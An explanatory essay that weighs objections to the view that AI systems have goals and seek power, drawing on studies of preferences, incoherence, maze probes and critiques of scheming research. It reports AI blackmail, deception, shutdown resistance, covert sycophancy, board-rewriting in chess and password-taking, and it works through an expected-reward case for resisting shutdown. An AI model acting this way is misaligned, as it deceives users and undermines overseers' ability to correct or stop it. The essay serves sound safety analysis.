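The argument about power requires only that a system have functional goals, meaning outcomes it reliably steers towards. It doesn't require conscious desires, though these may affect what we owe the system. Under either of the other accounts, we can find evidence of functional goals. If goals are internal representations, developers could in principle find a bad one before releasing a model. An interpretationist has to rely more on behaviour, which is risky if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

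### Predicting text and playing a part

The claim that models only predict text is roughly true of a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a language model doesn't start out as an optimiser, a system that steers towards the best score, and that developers have to train it to act as one. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is an attempt to do that, so the claim about text prediction is weaker for agents.

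Predicting text can also teach a model more than which words tend to follow which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a model that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to make its predictions. Saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" therefore describes its training task, but not what it learned in order to do that task well. However, a representation of a board isn't a goal, so the Othello result doesn't show that language models have goals.

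The role-play objection grants that a chatbot can talk and act as if it had goals. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023), an influential version of the objection, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. If it begs a user not to switch it off, it is producing what such a character would say, and its training data contains many stories about computers that beg for their lives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster convincingly. We can't infer from the character's actions on stage what the actor believes or wants, or how he will behave after the play.

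Even an AI agent that is only playing a role can cause real harm, because it may control a working email account. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warned that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the 2025 blackmail tests showed role play. But in an essay for Human Progress, he agrees that role play equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

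The actor comparison also works less well for chatbots because developers train them to play one character, a helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character's goals predict what the system does almost all the time, an interpretationist has little reason to deny that the system has those goals.

But if a model is playing a role and its behaviour depends on the scene, a high rate of blackmail in a thriller-like test is weak evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary office. Context also mattered in the harvest experiment, where a mention of morality was enough to make some models spare the animals. An agent whose behaviour changes so easily is unlikely to carry out a secret plan for years, though it could still do something terrible in a short time.

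### Drives that evolution gave animals

Boudry's main argument, based partly on a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, is that fears about power-seeking AI rest on a mistaken comparison with living things. Animals that didn't try to stay alive left fewer descendants, so self-preservation underlies almost everything animals do. Developers, by contrast, choose which AI systems to keep, much as breeders choose the tamest dogs. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the related argument in 2019 that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate.

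Boudry points out that no chess program resists being switched off, even when it is one move from checkmate. He thinks developers can give more advanced systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. They could also specify that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept what he says about animals, because they argue that an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The chess program is also a weak counterexample, because the only actions it can take are moves on the board. It can't represent the off switch or do anything about it, whereas an agent with access to a computer may be able to read and edit the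 program that shuts it down.

Setting the reward for resistance to zero may not deter an agent either. Suppose an engineer is about to switch off an agent halfway through a task that earns 1 if completed and 0 otherwise. If the agent complies, it gets 0. If it resists and finishes the task, it gets 0 when the developer notices and 1 when nobody does. Even a 5% chance of going unnoticed gives resisting an expected reward of 0.05, which is more than the agent gets for complying. The penalty works only if complying also earns something. If complying earned 0.5, resisting would have the higher expected reward only if the agent had a better than even chance of going unnoticed.

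Boudry's other condition, that the agent's goal applies only while it is running, is more promising. Shutdown then doesn't count as a failure, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But developers can't write this condition directly into a neural network. They have to train it in, and the agent may learn something slightly different.

The comparison with dog breeding also leaves out that companies want agents that finish the job, not only obedient ones. If an agent that works around obstacles finishes more jobs, a company may keep it, just as the broker's software kept the false deadline. Boudry accepts that systems that escaped human control and copied themselves could evolve a real drive to survive, and he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

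### Whether models have consistent preferences

If a model has goals, we would expect its choices to be consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 23 language models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair of outcomes, the model had to choose the one it preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

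They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the result in the brackets is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

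These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

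Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models, however, tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion. They also placed less value on futures in which their preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

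The ranking of lives may be partly a product of the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test on the same countries with two rating scales. A hierarchy appeared when the scale had no neutral answer, but the model's scores were much more alike across countries when a neutral answer was included. A model that rates all lives equally but has to pick one must break the tie, and it may break it the same way each time. This is a strong objection to the ranking of countries, but it doesn't explain consistent choices between outcomes that a model rates differently.

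A harder test is whether a model will work for what it claims to prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could use them to predict 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges compared the pieces without seeing this promise.

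| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to try hard v. not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" v. told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models to try hard improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a model is motivated by what it chooses. The models did produce worse work when success would fund something harmful, which complicates this conclusion a little. But the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction.

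People who want something also choose it when the choice has consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do, or at least begin, the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also preferred questions that led to the kind of abstract reflection they wrote when given free time.

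All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear, a tendency Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. This is the finding most relevant to manipulation. The size of the effect implies that, given a choice between such a question and one unlikely to have an unwelcome answer, a model would choose the first only about 14% of the time, other things being equal. A chatbot normally can't choose which questions it is asked, but one with the same tendency might steer the saver away from asking whether her fund is any good.

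More capable models had fewer preference cycles here too. The trend weakened when the researchers removed models that strongly favoured an option because of its position, and for professional tasks the remaining trend could have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues think developers didn't intend many of these preferences, since companies want models that do tedious work. That supports the worry that training can produce unintended aims. But a model can prefer metaphors to alphabetical lists without having a plan, and none of the experiments tested whether a model would give up something today to get its favourite task next week.

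### Whether failures look like the pursuit of a goal

Hägele and colleagues looked at mistakes instead of choices. If a model has the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it is what they call a hot mess, its mistakes should vary. They split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two AI agents are each supposed to order 10 boxes of paper for an office. The first always orders 14, which is 4 too many, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 0. The second orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16. Both agents have the same total error. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

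The researchers generally had each model attempt every question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both from 2025, and the tasks covered science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

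The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as varied as those of smaller models, or more so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They make an exception for cases where developers train a model towards the wrong target, which could produce consistent errors however capable the model is.

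*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the random share of a model's errors is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Suppose an older model fails 200 times in 1,000, half of them consistently and half at random. A newer one fails 10 times in 1,000, once consistently and nine times at random. The random share has risen from 50% to 90%, yet the newer model is much better at achieving its aims. The post also objects that the researchers assume models don't hide their aims.

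One of the researchers replied that he regretted parts of the blog post about the work. The team then revised the post to make clear that they had measured only one kind of incoherence. But he defended the paper, arguing that a model that hides its aims would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on those aims, because a model that waits for a better opportunity would show no bias until then.

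Two further posts criticise the interpretation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion because other explanations fit the same results. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer tasks but says the varied errors have several causes, which need different remedies.

The finding about longer tasks is evidence against one picture of AI risk, in which a system consistently follows a single plan through thousands of steps. It is weaker evidence against the risk from an agent that gets sidetracked but keeps returning to its task. The agents in the UK government test made mistakes, but one still kept up a deception through several objections.

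### A search for goals inside a model

In a newer test, Arghal and colleagues examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They put it in a series of simple mazes and told it to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole maze, so missing information couldn't explain its failures. It did worse in larger and more crowded mazes, but no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

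When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, and the agent picked it up 67.3% of the time.

This example shows the dispute about instrumental goals on a small scale. The agent can clearly pursue one thing as a means to another. But it is also drawn to a useless key, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games and stories it learned from. An observer who saw only that behavior might conclude that the agent wants to collect keys, though a learned association would explain it equally well.

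The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans for several moves ahead, and the agent's actions mostly fitted both. On the account that a goal requires an internal representation, this is fairly good evidence of a goal. But the study tested one model in a toy world, and the researchers had supplied the goal.

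### Whether the tests create the goals

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed research on scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many researchers thought a breakthrough was near. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

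Summerfield and colleagues find four similar weaknesses in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A famous report has GPT-4 hiring a worker online and pretending to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the website, and used it on the model's behalf.
- **Missing controls.** Researchers who told models to underperform found that they underperformed, which may show only that models follow instructions.
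- **Unclear theory.** Few studies say in advance what result would count against scheming.
- **Loaded language.** Researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming" when simpler descriptions would fit.

The criticism of controls is especially damaging to tests that give a model two conflicting instructions. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing the sinister story with a harmless one, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between desserts, although the test has the same structure.

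They don't conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also consider some results better supported, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. A test that supplies a goal can still be useful, because people will also supply goals to agents outside the laboratory. Such a test shows what an agent might do with the goal, but not whether the agent would have formed it.

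The review appeared in July 2025, before the incidents of 2026 in which agents attacked real companies and maintainers. Those incidents weaken part of the criticism, since nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into deceiving anyone. But the incidents had no control group, and most of what we know about the agents' aims comes from reading their written reasoning afterwards. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such reasoning shows how a model reached its decision.

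### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the assumption that it will become an independent species with its own ambitions.

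They answer the fear of misaligned goals mainly by arguing that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. An agent that pursued its instructions to absurd lengths would fail at this stage. For misaligned systems that pass anyway, they favour ordinary safety engineering, such as limits on access, monitoring and backup systems.

Critics, including the AI Futures Project, reply that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies and may speed up its own development, which would leave less time to learn from failures. They also doubt that people can keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. Another weakness is that people don't always wait for proof of reliability. For example, the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh left it running for days afterwards.

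Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't depend on whether AI systems have goals. A company could accept that its agents reliably steer towards outcomes and still treat them as a normal technology by restricting what they can access. The position is therefore best understood as a forecast of how people will use AI, so careless use is stronger evidence against it than any experiment on AI systems' preferences.

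### Which worries depend on goals

Even if every version of the objection were right, several of the dangers would remain.

| Worry | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to sell a worthless fund | No goal of its own, because the fraudster supplies the aim |
| A chatbot flatters people who reward flattery | A habit learned in training |
| A planner leaves patients in pain | A target that omits pain |
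| An agent threatens someone because a story would go that way | A role and the access to act on it |
| An agent takes a password to finish a report | A functional goal that lasts as long as the task |
| Agents gather power for years or resist retraining | Stable goals that last from one task to the next |

The evidence for goals that last as long as a task is fairly good. An agent that tries another route when the first one fails is steering towards an outcome in the sense that matters, whether or not it feels anything. These tasks are also getting longer. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR's tests can measure reliably. An agent working on a task that long has time to run into many obstacles to its goal, and people can be among them.

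Evidence for goals that outlast the task is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured consistent preferences, but similar ones had no detectable effect on how hard models worked in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Long-term power-seeking would also be difficult if separate copies of a model pursued different ends, because they might undo each other's work, so the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found is reassuring. However, developers are trying to make agents more reliable over long tasks, and an agent whose memory carries over between jobs could keep a goal for longer than any of these experiments lasted.
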